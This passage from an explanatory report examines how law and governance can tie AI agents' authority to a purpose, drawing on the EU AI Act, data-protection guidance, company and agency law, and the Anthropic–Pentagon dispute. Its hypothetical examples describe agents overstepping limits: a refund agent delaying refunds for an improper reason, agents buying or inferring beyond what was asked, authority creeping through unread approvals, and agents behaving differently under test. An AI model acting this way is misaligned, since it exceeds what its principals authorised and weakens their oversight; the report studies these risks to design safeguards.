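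The firm could not easily avoid this by rearranging the work. If it used one agent to summarize the CVs and another to rank the summaries, the draft guidelines would treat the two as a single system, according to Wilson Sonsini. Having a manager make the final choice would not help either. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* notes that under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for.

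Article 25 applies only to changes that lead to a high-risk use. The furniture shop's refund agent could also start handling late deliveries, cancelled orders and closed accounts. Its authority would grow a great deal, but the shop would have no new duties under Article 25 because none of these uses falls under Annex III. A system that was already high-risk and moved to another high-risk use might count as "substantially modified", since the definition includes some changes that alter the assessed purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility passes between companies.

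The depression detector shows how this differs from what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want. If a recruitment company used it on applicants, the Act would treat it as a high-risk system and might prohibit it under a ban on most emotion recognition at work. The Act would also require transparency about the purpose for which the hospital had collected the recordings. But as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out, the new purpose would not have to be compatible with the original one, and the hospital could still sell the model. They first made this criticism before the Act's text was final, but in a talk after it became law, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still said that neither the Act nor the GDPR covered the reuse of trained models.

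None of these duties applies yet. The provisions on high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Articles 25 and 26 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Article 25 won't affect the haulage firm's ranking of applicants for another year, but the GDPR already applies to the CVs.

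Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that these rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. People often give a system a new use without changing its design, as the haulage firm did. A regulator could argue that the new use puts the system into service again, but the courts have not had to decide this.

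### What regulators tell organizations that use agents

Data-protection authorities have begun to apply the existing rules to AI agents. In January 2026, the ICO warned that organisations might set purposes broad enough to cover anything an agent could do. It wants them to specify a purpose for each stage of processing, including the processing of information an agent gathers while it works. It also tells them not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day.

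An agent may use data in ways that go beyond its stated purpose, even when that purpose is clear. The ICO expects that more capable agents could reuse information collected for something else, or look for new personal information without the person's knowledge. An agent could also infer something sensitive during an unrelated task. If a company asks an agent to book a team dinner, the agent might conclude from someone's past orders that she is pregnant. The company would need to have anticipated this, and either have a lawful basis for the inference or restrict the agent's ability to make it.

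*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data. The organization's purpose is whatever it uses the agent for. In one example, an agent notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks the weather and buys the tickets. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same, and the AEPD would ask the same questions about purpose and necessity in each case. Organizations can therefore test a vague purpose by considering whether they would give a person the same task. For example, a manager who would not tell a travel agent to read all of an employee's email has no better reason to let software do so.

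The comparison has limits, and the AEPD recognizes that an agent can change the context and scope of the processing and add new purposes. It therefore expects an organization that adds an agent to an existing process to review whether the process still complies. It also worries that some tools are so easy to use that unqualified staff build agents outside the organization's policies. Such an agent may have no stated purpose to compare its work with.

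Much of the guidance concerns memory. Agents store facts and past events to do better next time, and one agent may work on several tasks with different purposes. An organization could keep everything in one store and let the agent choose what is relevant, or it could divide the memory by purpose, case and user. The AEPD describes both designs and compromises between them, but it wants at least the contexts of different processing activities kept apart. For instance, a password that someone supplied for one purpose should not be available when the agent reaches a login page during a task with a different purpose.

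That example concerns authority as much as privacy. The travel agent that stores an employee's airline password can spend money with it, and if the password were available in every context, the agent could spend money for reasons the employee never considered. Separate memories would limit the agent's actions as well as its access to information, but the logs of a shared language model may still combine information from all the tasks. The AEPD warns that such logs can become collection points for data about many people, particularly when an outside company runs the model.

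### How far the rules reach authority to act

The EU comes closest to a purpose-bound grant in its rules on police face recognition. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, police who want to search recorded footage for a particular suspect will need authorization from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. They may request it up to 48 hours after starting the search. They don't need it when first identifying a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, and if the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data linked to the search. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the software's output.

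This rule limits an act, specifies its purpose and lets a court or another authority refuse permission. It is more like the conditions on American tax records than the compatibility test, because a judge can check whether there is a named offence. It is very narrow, and the delay to the high-risk rules also applies to it.

The Act can also limit a system's authority through the instructions for use. If the maker of a recruitment system specifies that a person must confirm every rejection, an employer that lets the system send rejections without that confirmation breaks its duty as a deployer. This could prevent a safeguard rollback, but the protection depends on what the maker wrote. Because human involvement does not affect the high-risk classification, a system that recommends rejections and one that issues them can fall into the same class, although the second has much more authority.

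Article 22 of the GDPR also generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A job applicant could use this right against a system that rejects candidates on its own. A customer denied a £90 refund probably could not. A company whose AI agent deletes its database could not use it either, because the right protects only individuals.

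The AEPD lets the organization choose an agent's level of autonomy. The agent can propose actions for a person to carry out, or act while a person watches. The organization must consider whether the agent's actions can be reversed and whether there is enough supervision. But it can give the agent more autonomy without changing the purpose for which it processes data, so purpose limitation may give no grounds to object. The ICO similarly describes agents that can buy things up to a set amount and must ask permission to spend more. It presents this limit as a control that users can already set, but purpose limitation does not require them to set one. The ICO also excluded "collective disempowerment", job losses and effects on competition from the scope of its report.

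Private users have still less protection from these rules. The AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so Article 26 does not oblige someone who sends an agent to look for cheap eggs to follow any instructions for use. More fundamentally, the provider sets the intended purpose. A shopping agent that buys eggs is doing what its maker designed it to do, even if its user asked only for a price. Whether the purchase was out of scope depends on what the user authorized, which the Act's definition of intended purpose does not include.

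## What happened when law tied other delegates' powers to a purpose?

Since at least the nineteenth century, long before the law limited what people may do with data, judges and legislators have tied the powers of companies, directors, ministers and agents to particular purposes. Some of those limits became almost meaningless, and similar limits on an AI agent could fail in the same way.

### Companies and their objects

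The British Companies Act of 1862 required a company to state its objects, meaning the business it existed to carry on, in a founding document called the memorandum. Anything a company did outside its objects was *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") and had no legal effect. This protected shareholders and lenders. An investor in a brewery could expect the directors not to spend the money on a silver mine.

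The leading case concerned the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company, whose stated objects included making railway carriages and acting as mechanical engineers and "general contractors". Its directors bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor called Riche to build it. The company later backed out, and Riche sued. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the contract was void. The Lords read "general contractors" together with the words around it and limited it to contracts connected with mechanical engineering, which did not cover building a railway. They added that even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made the contract valid, because the company had never had the power to make it.

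If an AI agent's grant of authority were equally strict, every vague phrase in it would be read in light of the specific ones, and the agent's owner could not excuse a breach afterwards. British companies were subject to such a rule for decades, and their lawyers gradually found ways around it.

Company founders prudently began by listing every business that their company might enter, because until 1890 a company had no general power to change its objects. The courts responded by looking for the main object and treating the others as subordinate to it. In 1882 the Court of Appeal considered the German Date Coffee Company, formed to make a coffee substitute from dates under a German patent. Germany refused the patent. The company was making date coffee in Hamburg anyway, but the court wound it up because, without the patent, it could no longer do what its investors had paid for.

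Drafters then added a sentence declaring that each item on the list was an independent object. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a rubber and tobacco company with about thirty such items had underwritten shares in an oil company. The Lords disliked the practice, and Lord Wrenbury complained that memoranda now tended to "bury beneath a mass of words" a company's real purpose. But the registrar of companies had accepted this company's memorandum, and his certificate was conclusive. The Lords gave the words their ordinary meaning and held that the company could deal in oil shares.

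*Bell Houses v City Wall Properties* (1966) went further. A housebuilder's memorandum allowed it to carry on any other business that its directors thought it could usefully combine with its existing ones. The company claimed a £20,000 fee for introducing another developer to a financier, and the developer replied that arranging finance was outside the company's objects. The Court of Appeal held that the directors' honest opinion was enough to bring the work within the objects, so the limit on the company now depended largely on what its directors believed.

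Parliament then made the drafting unnecessary. From 1991 a company could register as a "general commercial company", which could carry on any trade or business. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles, the internal rules its shareholders adopt, specifically restrict them.

Hardly anyone had a reason to defend the old rule. Directors wanted flexibility, shareholders in a profitable company rarely objected to a new line of business, and the rule often hurt outsiders. In a 1953 case, a dressmaking company started making veneered panels, and a fuel merchant supplied coke for its factory. When the company failed, the court rejected the merchant's claim for payment. The law presumed that he knew the company's registered objects, and he could see from its notepaper that it was now making panels. Parliament has since protected outsiders who deal with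 a company in good faith. If directors exceed a restriction in the articles, the contract generally stands and the directors answer to the company for the breach. A shareholder can ask a court to stop a planned breach, but not once the company has committed itself.

Objects clauses became broad because specific wording was risky for drafters and broad wording had no drawback for them. A firm that deploys an AI agent is in much the same position. Each time the agent declines a useful job, somebody will want to add a line to its grant, and eventually that line will be "any other task that supports the business". A grant that lets an agent do whatever it judges helpful has the same defect as the housebuilder's memorandum, and many users write such grants on the first day. Interpreting general words narrowly, as the Lords did in 1875, helps only until drafters learn to rule out that interpretation.

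Somebody also has to bear the cost when an agent acts outside its authority. If a purchasing agent orders £5,000 of timber that its grant of authority does not cover, cancelling the order leaves the loss with a merchant who never saw the grant. Upholding the order leaves the loss with the agent's owner, which is probably fairer in ordinary trade, since the owner chose to use the agent. But then the limit has to prevent the purchase, because the law will not undo it afterwards.

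Public bodies still face strict limits on their powers. In 1991 the House of Lords held that English councils had no power to enter into interest-rate swaps, which Hammersmith and Fulham council had used to speculate on a huge scale. The swaps were void, and the banks on the other side suffered large losses. The ruling was harsh, but it gave every bank a strong reason to check a council's powers before dealing with one again. Sellers might similarly insist on seeing an AI agent's grant of authority if they stood to lose any sale that exceeded it.

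### Using a power for the wrong reason

A delegate can follow the exact terms of a grant of power and still abuse that power. English law addresses this with the proper-purpose rule, which allows a director to use a power only for the purpose for which the company granted it.

*Eclairs Group v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015) shows how the rule works. The directors of JKX feared that two minority shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, were trying to take control. JKX's articles let the board ask who had an interest in the company's shares, and suspend the votes attached to those shares if it had reasonable cause to think an answer was false. The board used this power against both shareholders just before the 2013 annual meeting. The Supreme Court held the suspension invalid because the power existed to obtain information and the board had used it to influence the vote. Lord Sumption explained that the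 rule concerns acts that are within the scope of a power but done for an improper reason.

Judges apply a similar rule to ministers. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England complained that a milk-marketing scheme paid them too little. The Act allowed the minister to refer such complaints to a committee of investigation, and its wording seemed to leave the choice entirely to him. He refused. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act. Letters from his department suggested that he had refused partly because he feared political pressure if the committee agreed with the farmers, which was not a proper reason. The Lords required him to reconsider. The committee later supported the farmers, but the minister still declined to change the scheme. The rule required him to have a proper reason for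 how he used his power to refer complaints, but it did not determine what he should do about the milk price.

To apply the rule, a court has to establish why the power exists and why the person used it. Few companies write down the purpose of each power, but Lord Sumption thought it was usually obvious from the context and from what the power does. Finding out why someone used a power is harder, since directors rarely admit to a bad reason, so judges check the official explanation against emails, minutes and timing. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), directors said they had issued new shares to raise money. The company did need money, but after looking at how urgent the need was and at the form of the share issue, the judges concluded that the main purpose was to turn the majority shareholders into a minority.

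Suppose the furniture shop lets its refund agent hold a refund for up to 14 days to check for fraud. The agent starts holding refunds for customers who seem likely to give up if they have to wait. Each hold is a permitted action within the time limit, so a list of permitted functions would not catch the abuse, but a proper-purpose rule would if someone could show why the agent chose those customers.

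That is difficult with a machine. A court can cross-examine a director, and a director who lies on oath risks prison. An AI agent can also explain its action, but the explanation may not match the actual cause, and the agent faces no penalty if it is false. So far, courts have tended to look to a person's state of mind instead. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that B2C2, the program's owner, must have known they were a mistake. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because the program was deterministic and could only do what he had written. That reasoning works less well for an agent built on a language model, since nobody writes out its response to each situation.

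In another way, a machine is easier to investigate than a director. Lord Sumption suggested that when directors have mixed motives, a court should consider whether they would have made the same decision without the improper one. Most of his colleagues left the point undecided, and answering that question about people always involves some guesswork. The shop could test its agent directly by taking the claims the agent had delayed, changing only the details suggesting that the customer might give up, and running each claim again many times. If the delays mostly disappeared, that would be good evidence of an improper purpose. The shop would need complete records and the same version of the model, and an agent may behave differently in a test. The shop should also check its own instructions, because an agent told to keep refund costs down may be following its manager's purpose.

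### Authority through silence

In agency law, a delegate's authority can grow without anyone rewriting the grant. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. The principal can communicate this through words, conduct, or sometimes silence.

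Suppose a café owner asks an assistant to reorder coffee when it runs low. The assistant also orders milk, and the owner pays the bill without comment. Over the next few months the assistant adds pastries, then paper cups, and the owner pays for those too. One day the assistant orders £300 of cakes from a bakery, and the owner objects that the job was only to buy coffee.

The owner probably ratified the milk purchase by paying for it. Ratification means accepting an unauthorized act afterwards, so that the law treats it as authorized from the start. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can ratify an act expressly or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent, such as keeping the goods and paying for them.

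Ratification covers only past acts. But the institute's earlier *Restatement (Second)*, from 1958, explained that acquiescence in a series of unauthorized acts indicates permission to perform similar acts in future. After months of paid bills, the assistant could reasonably believe that buying supplies was now part of the job, and cakes are much like pastries. The bakery may also be able to argue apparent authority, which arises when a principal's behaviour leads an outsider to believe that the agent has permission. The owner might still win because £300 is a lot to spend on cake, but it would now be hard to argue that the assistant had authority to buy only coffee.

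Function creep can expand an agent's legal authority. When a principal doesn't object to an excess because it is too small to dispute, that failure to object can make the next one legitimate. This is because agency law considers what the agent could reasonably believe at the time of the act, so earlier extensions count in favour of later ones. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organization has to compare a new use of data with the purpose for which it first collected the data.

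The *Restatement* describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents, so a court would not apply these rules to an AI system as it would to the café's assistant. But anyone who designs an AI agent with a memory has to decide how the agent should interpret silence. If it records that its user did not object to the milk and treats that as permission for pastries, its authority will grow as the assistant's did, and probably faster.

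Silence is also weaker evidence of approval when the agent is an AI. The café owner saw each bill and had to pay it, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of actions overnight that nobody reads about. The *Restatement* partly allows for this, because ratification does not bind a principal who was unaware of the material facts and did not know that anything was missing. But a principal who knows that details are missing and approves anyway takes the risk. Many people who approve an AI agent's requests without reading them are in that position.

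In *Overlaying Governance*, computer scientists Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat each delegation to an AI agent as a contract that specifies its constraints and purposes. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent's scope must be narrower than the first's. The software checks each action against the agent's identity and current authority. A user might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or let it read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. Under such a system, an agent could not acquire authority over budgets just because nobody had complained about an earlier edit.

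The user could still grant that authority deliberately. *Ashbury* is the exception, since even all the shareholders could not ratify what the directors had done. Few principals would accept such a restriction on themselves, and it is doubtful how far they can bind themselves.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

AI suppliers also write purpose limits into their contracts, and in 2026 one of these led to a major legal dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed more than its commercial terms did, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

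The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The department did not treat the limits as a security problem at first. While they were in force, it cleared Anthropic to support classified projects and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

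That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

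Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth made a formal designation on 3 March, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A term allowing any lawful use resembles the unrestricted objects, or purposes, of a modern British company. The general law still applies, but the term adds no further limit.

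Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use might be one that no legislator had considered. Germany's constitutional court had a similar concern when it required a separate justification for automated analysis of police data. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

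The government's case rests on accountability and trust. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but did not choose Anthropic.

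The department also said it could not rely on Anthropic to leave the model alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), one reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

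The government later gave up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the department had installed it. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Law & Crime, the government argued instead that the company might secretly build limits into a future version and that the department's tests might miss them. The two restrictions in dispute were open contract terms that the department could read before it signed, though a military has good reason to fear hidden limits in its software. The episode with the contractor also shows how hard it is for a supplier to police a purpose limit. Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude, so it could learn about a use only by asking, and the department treated its question as a threat.

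Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost all its claims on 27 August 2026. She inferred the government's purpose from its conduct, much as the English judges did in *Howard Smith*. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The department had kept negotiating a contract after the designation, and it was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model. She wrote that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but stressed that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

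The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September under a different and broader statute. It upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the department could not keep using an old one for ever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

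Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, and thought it did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of malice. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking a designation.

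Under the majority's reading of this statute, a supplier that openly trains a model to respect a purpose limit could count as a security risk. Europe's AI Act gives a supplier's exclusions more weight. Under Article 25, a customer who ignores one can take on the supplier's legal duties, but the Act exempts military systems.

Judge Lin's ruling set aside one designation, and the other remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's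 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

The department has stopped using Claude. It had planned to finish removing it by the end of August but needed about two more months because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report based on the BBC's. The department has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Palantir's military software had included Claude, but its technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but they no longer limit what the department does with AI. Hegseth's January order requires the department's contracts with other suppliers to allow any lawful use.

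## How could a grant of authority to AI be written so that small extensions are caught?

To avoid cases like that of the café owner, who ended up authorizing pastries by paying for milk, a grant of authority should describe the AI system as it was when somebody approved it, in enough detail for a reviewer to see even small changes since.

As with the furniture shop's refund agent, a statement of purpose alone would miss some of the growth. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to write letters. The office is invented, but its grant might contain these entries:

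- Purpose: to tell claimants what officers have decided about their claims.
- Permitted actions: drafting letters, and posting them once an officer has approved them.
- Data: the claimant's name and address, and the officer's note of the decision.
- People affected: people who claim housing benefit.
- Human review: an officer reads every letter before it goes out.
- Model: the version that the office tested in March, with no access to the web.
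- Who may change this grant: the head of the office and its welfare-rights adviser, jointly and in writing.

Ibrahim and Li describe other terms a grant can include, such as an expiry date, a limit on how many times an agent may pass its authority on, and a requirement that several principals approve. An expiry date is particularly useful against function creep because the system loses its authority if nobody acts, rather than gaining more as the café assistant did.

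### A mandate or an agenda

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) calls the grant of authority a mandate. It records the agent's goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and constraints, and the principal can revoke it. The principal can widen it only by formally amending it. If a team leader told the assistant to sort the new claims by urgency, Ferreira would treat this as an instruction, which can direct an agent only within the authority it already has. The agent may learn to do its job better, but it cannot gain authority by learning.

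In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a "normative agenda", which the principal also writes before the agent starts work. Besides purposes and limits on authority, it contains values and commitments to guide the agent where the rules give no clear answer, and conditions under which the agent must hand a case back to a person. In their example, an agent manages a research group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader notices this only when she looks at the whole week, and then revises the agenda to protect time for students.

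The two accounts differ most on how readily the document should change. Baum and colleagues want the principal to revise the agenda whenever an inspection finds something the agenda left out. Ferreira allows changes to authority only through explicit approval. The mandate is safer against function creep, because an agenda that is revised every week can gradually expand if each version starts from the last. But a mandate alone might not have revealed the problem with the students, since the agent was allowed to decline each of those meetings.

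An organization could combine the two arrangements by requiring a formal amendment to change the limits but not to change the guidance on working within them. The benefits office could then tell the assistant at any time to explain in each refusal letter how to appeal. Both papers are theoretical, so we don't know how well either arrangement would work in a busy office.

### Five small steps

Suppose the benefits office expands the assistant's role in five steps over two years. Under its rule, a change in one feature of the grant is compatible, and a change in two or more needs fresh authorization. The table shows the result of applying that rule in two ways.

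| Step | What the assistant newly does | Main feature that changes | Compared with the step before | Compared with the original grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads whole case files | Data | 1 change: passes | 1 change: passes |
| 2 | Writes to people who claim any benefit | People affected | 1 change: passes | 2 changes: fails |
| 3 | Ranks cases for officers to deal with | Purpose | 1 change: passes | 3 changes: fails |
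| 4 | Sends letters that no officer has read | Human review | 1 change: passes | 4 changes: fails |
| 5 | Makes final decisions on claims | Permitted actions | 1 change: passes | 5 changes: fails |

A grant can catch small extensions by requiring the office to compare each step with the original grant. Software approved to draft letters would then fail the check at the second step. If the office compares each step only with the one before, every step can pass, and the same software can end up deciding who gets money. More generally, if each check allows a change of at most *d*, comparing with the previous step lets *n* steps move a system as far as *n* × *d* from the original grant, while comparing with the original grant keeps it within *d*, however many steps there are.

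A step that fails the test can still go ahead if the people named in the grant allow it. They would probably let the assistant write to more claimants, since that is fairly harmless, but they would be considering the expansion of its authority while the expansion was still small.

Counting changes is a crude test, since the table counts only the main change at each step. Ranking cases, for example, is both a new action and a new purpose, and a manager who wants the change is unlikely to count strictly. The rule would also let the office go straight from drafting letters to making final decisions if the office treated that as a single change. The grant should therefore name some changes that always need authorization, such as any reduction in human review or any power to decide a claim. For other changes, the count can prompt a closer look.

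### Five questions about authority

For that closer look, the office could adapt the five factors that the GDPR uses to judge a new use of data:

1. How closely is the new task linked to the one in the original grant?
2. What did the people who approved the grant, and the people it affects, have reason to expect?
3. What kind of power does the task involve, and can anyone undo its effects?
4. What happens to someone if the system gets it wrong?
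5. Which checks remain, and would they catch the mistake?

In the third step, the assistant starts ranking cases. It already reads every file by then, so its manager can present a ranked list as a minor convenience. But ranking is only weakly linked to the original task, because telling someone about a decision is different from choosing whose claim an officer considers first. The head of the office approved software for writing letters, and claimants would expect officers to take claims in order or to judge for themselves which are urgent.

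An officer with 200 open claims may take weeks to reach the bottom of a ranked list, even though the ranking is not a formal decision and the officer can ignore it. The claimant can't get that time back. A long wait for housing benefit could make someone lose their home, which is far more serious than the phone call usually needed to clear up a badly worded letter.

The original safeguard would not catch errors in the ranking. Officers check the assistant's work by reading its decision letters, but someone whose claim nobody has considered doesn't get a letter.

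Ranking therefore needs new authorization. The office might reasonably grant it with an added check, such as an officer reviewing ten claims from the bottom of the list each week. As under the GDPR, much depends on who answers the questions, and it should not be the manager who wants the ranked list. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that the agent must not set its own limits while working. Accountable people should decide in advance which actions need review and which decisions they may never delegate.

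### Approving growth in advance

If every improvement needed a new approval, the office would soon stop improving the assistant or stop asking for approval. Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before changing a device's intended use or making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Makers of AI software often want to retrain it on new data, and under this rule each retraining could require another application.

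The FDA can now approve some later changes to a device when it approves the device itself, through a predetermined change control plan. According to *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts: a description of each planned change, the manufacturer's method for developing and testing it (including the results it must achieve), and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition recommends the same contents.

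For example, a company that sells software for examining photographs of skin might plan to retrain the software on more photographs and make it work with new camera models. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. If the company departs from the plan, it generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to have the product seized.

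Every change made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, so a company cannot use one plan to give itself a broader one. The FDA also recommends that the labelling mention the plan and describe the changes made under it, so that users learn about them.

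Companies have tried to stretch these limits. *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports a talk by Jessica Paulsen of the FDA, who said that some applicants "shoot for the moon" and even try to change the intended use. Others found it hard to judge how much detail to give. Paulsen warned against broad categories or a "laundry list" of possible changes and recommended a "handful" instead. At the time, the FDA and the industry were still learning how to use the plans.

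The benefits office could have attached a similar plan to its original grant. The plan might have let the assistant write to people who claim other benefits, once officers had compared 300 of its drafts for each new benefit with staff letters and found no more errors in the drafts. The second step would then have gone ahead without another approval. The plan could not have covered ranking, which is outside the original purpose.

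The benefits office has no equivalent of the FDA, which is independent of the companies that apply to it and can refuse a vague plan. If the manager who wants the assistant to do more also writes and approves the plan, the plan will probably allow whatever the manager wants.

### How narrow must the purpose be?

A purpose is narrow enough to be useful if people can name tasks it forbids that they would like the system to do. "Supporting the administration of benefits" fails this test because it covers all five of the office's steps. The grant's purpose, telling claimants what officers have decided, excludes ranking cases and making decisions.

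But even this purpose would rule out only two of the five steps. The other three, which are reading whole case files, writing to more people and sending letters that no staff member has read, all help to tell claimants about decisions. The office can catch them only because the grant has separate entries for data, people and human review.

The grant's choice of verb also matters. Dykstra points out that software needs different authority to recommend a change to a firewall, which controls the traffic entering a network, than to make the change. A purpose such as "handling correspondence" doesn't make this distinction, because it could mean drafting letters, sending them or deciding what they should offer.

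A purpose can also be too narrow. If the grant covered only letters refusing housing benefit to single tenants, the office would have to amend it every few weeks, and the people approving the amendments would soon stop reading them. They would also be tempted to replace the grant with a much broader one, as companies did with their objects clauses. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant consideration in advance. The office can settle for a purpose that excludes the extensions it can foresee and would worry about, and give the assistant a rule for handing back cases that don't fit.

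### Resetting the comparison

Comparing each step with the original grant stops working if every reauthorization replaces that grant as the baseline. Suppose the benefits office reauthorizes the assistant at the second step, when it starts writing to more claimants. Ranking cases is then only one change away from the new grant, so it passes without another reauthorization. Sending letters unread is the second change, so the office reauthorizes the assistant again. Making final decisions on claims is now one change away from the latest grant, so it also passes, even though nobody has approved it.

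The FDA's rules allow a similar reset but require a formal decision first. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorized before those changes. But once the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later application, manufacturers can compare new devices with that version. A long series of clearances could therefore still produce a device very different from the first.

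Forbidding resets would be too strict, because the benefits office may one day have good reasons to let software decide simple claims. But the people who approve that change should see how much the assistant's role has already grown. The office could keep the first grant on file and require every request for reauthorization to list all the changes since then. At the fourth step, the head of the office would have to sign a page stating that software approved for drafting letters from officers' notes now reads whole files, writes to everyone, ranks cases and will send its letters unread.

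The grant can also set an outer limit that ordinary extensions cannot move. Zhang and Zhang call this a ceiling and write the rule as *P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*, where *P*′ is the authority proposed for the agent at a given moment and *B* is everything the ceiling allows. The agent gets *P*, the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. Its authority can shrink freely but can grow only if evidence supports the increase. Only the user can raise the ceiling, by issuing a new grant. If the benefits office set a ceiling that excluded deciding claims, the assistant could not acquire that power as a by-product of earlier approvals, so someone would have to propose it openly.

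### A stronger model or a weaker check

Like the furniture shop, the benefits office may install a stronger model and leave the rest of the grant unchanged. While reading whole case files, the new model might find that a claimant's account differs from a neighbour's and draft a letter asking about it. The software might then be investigating people, though the office approved it to pass on officers' decisions.

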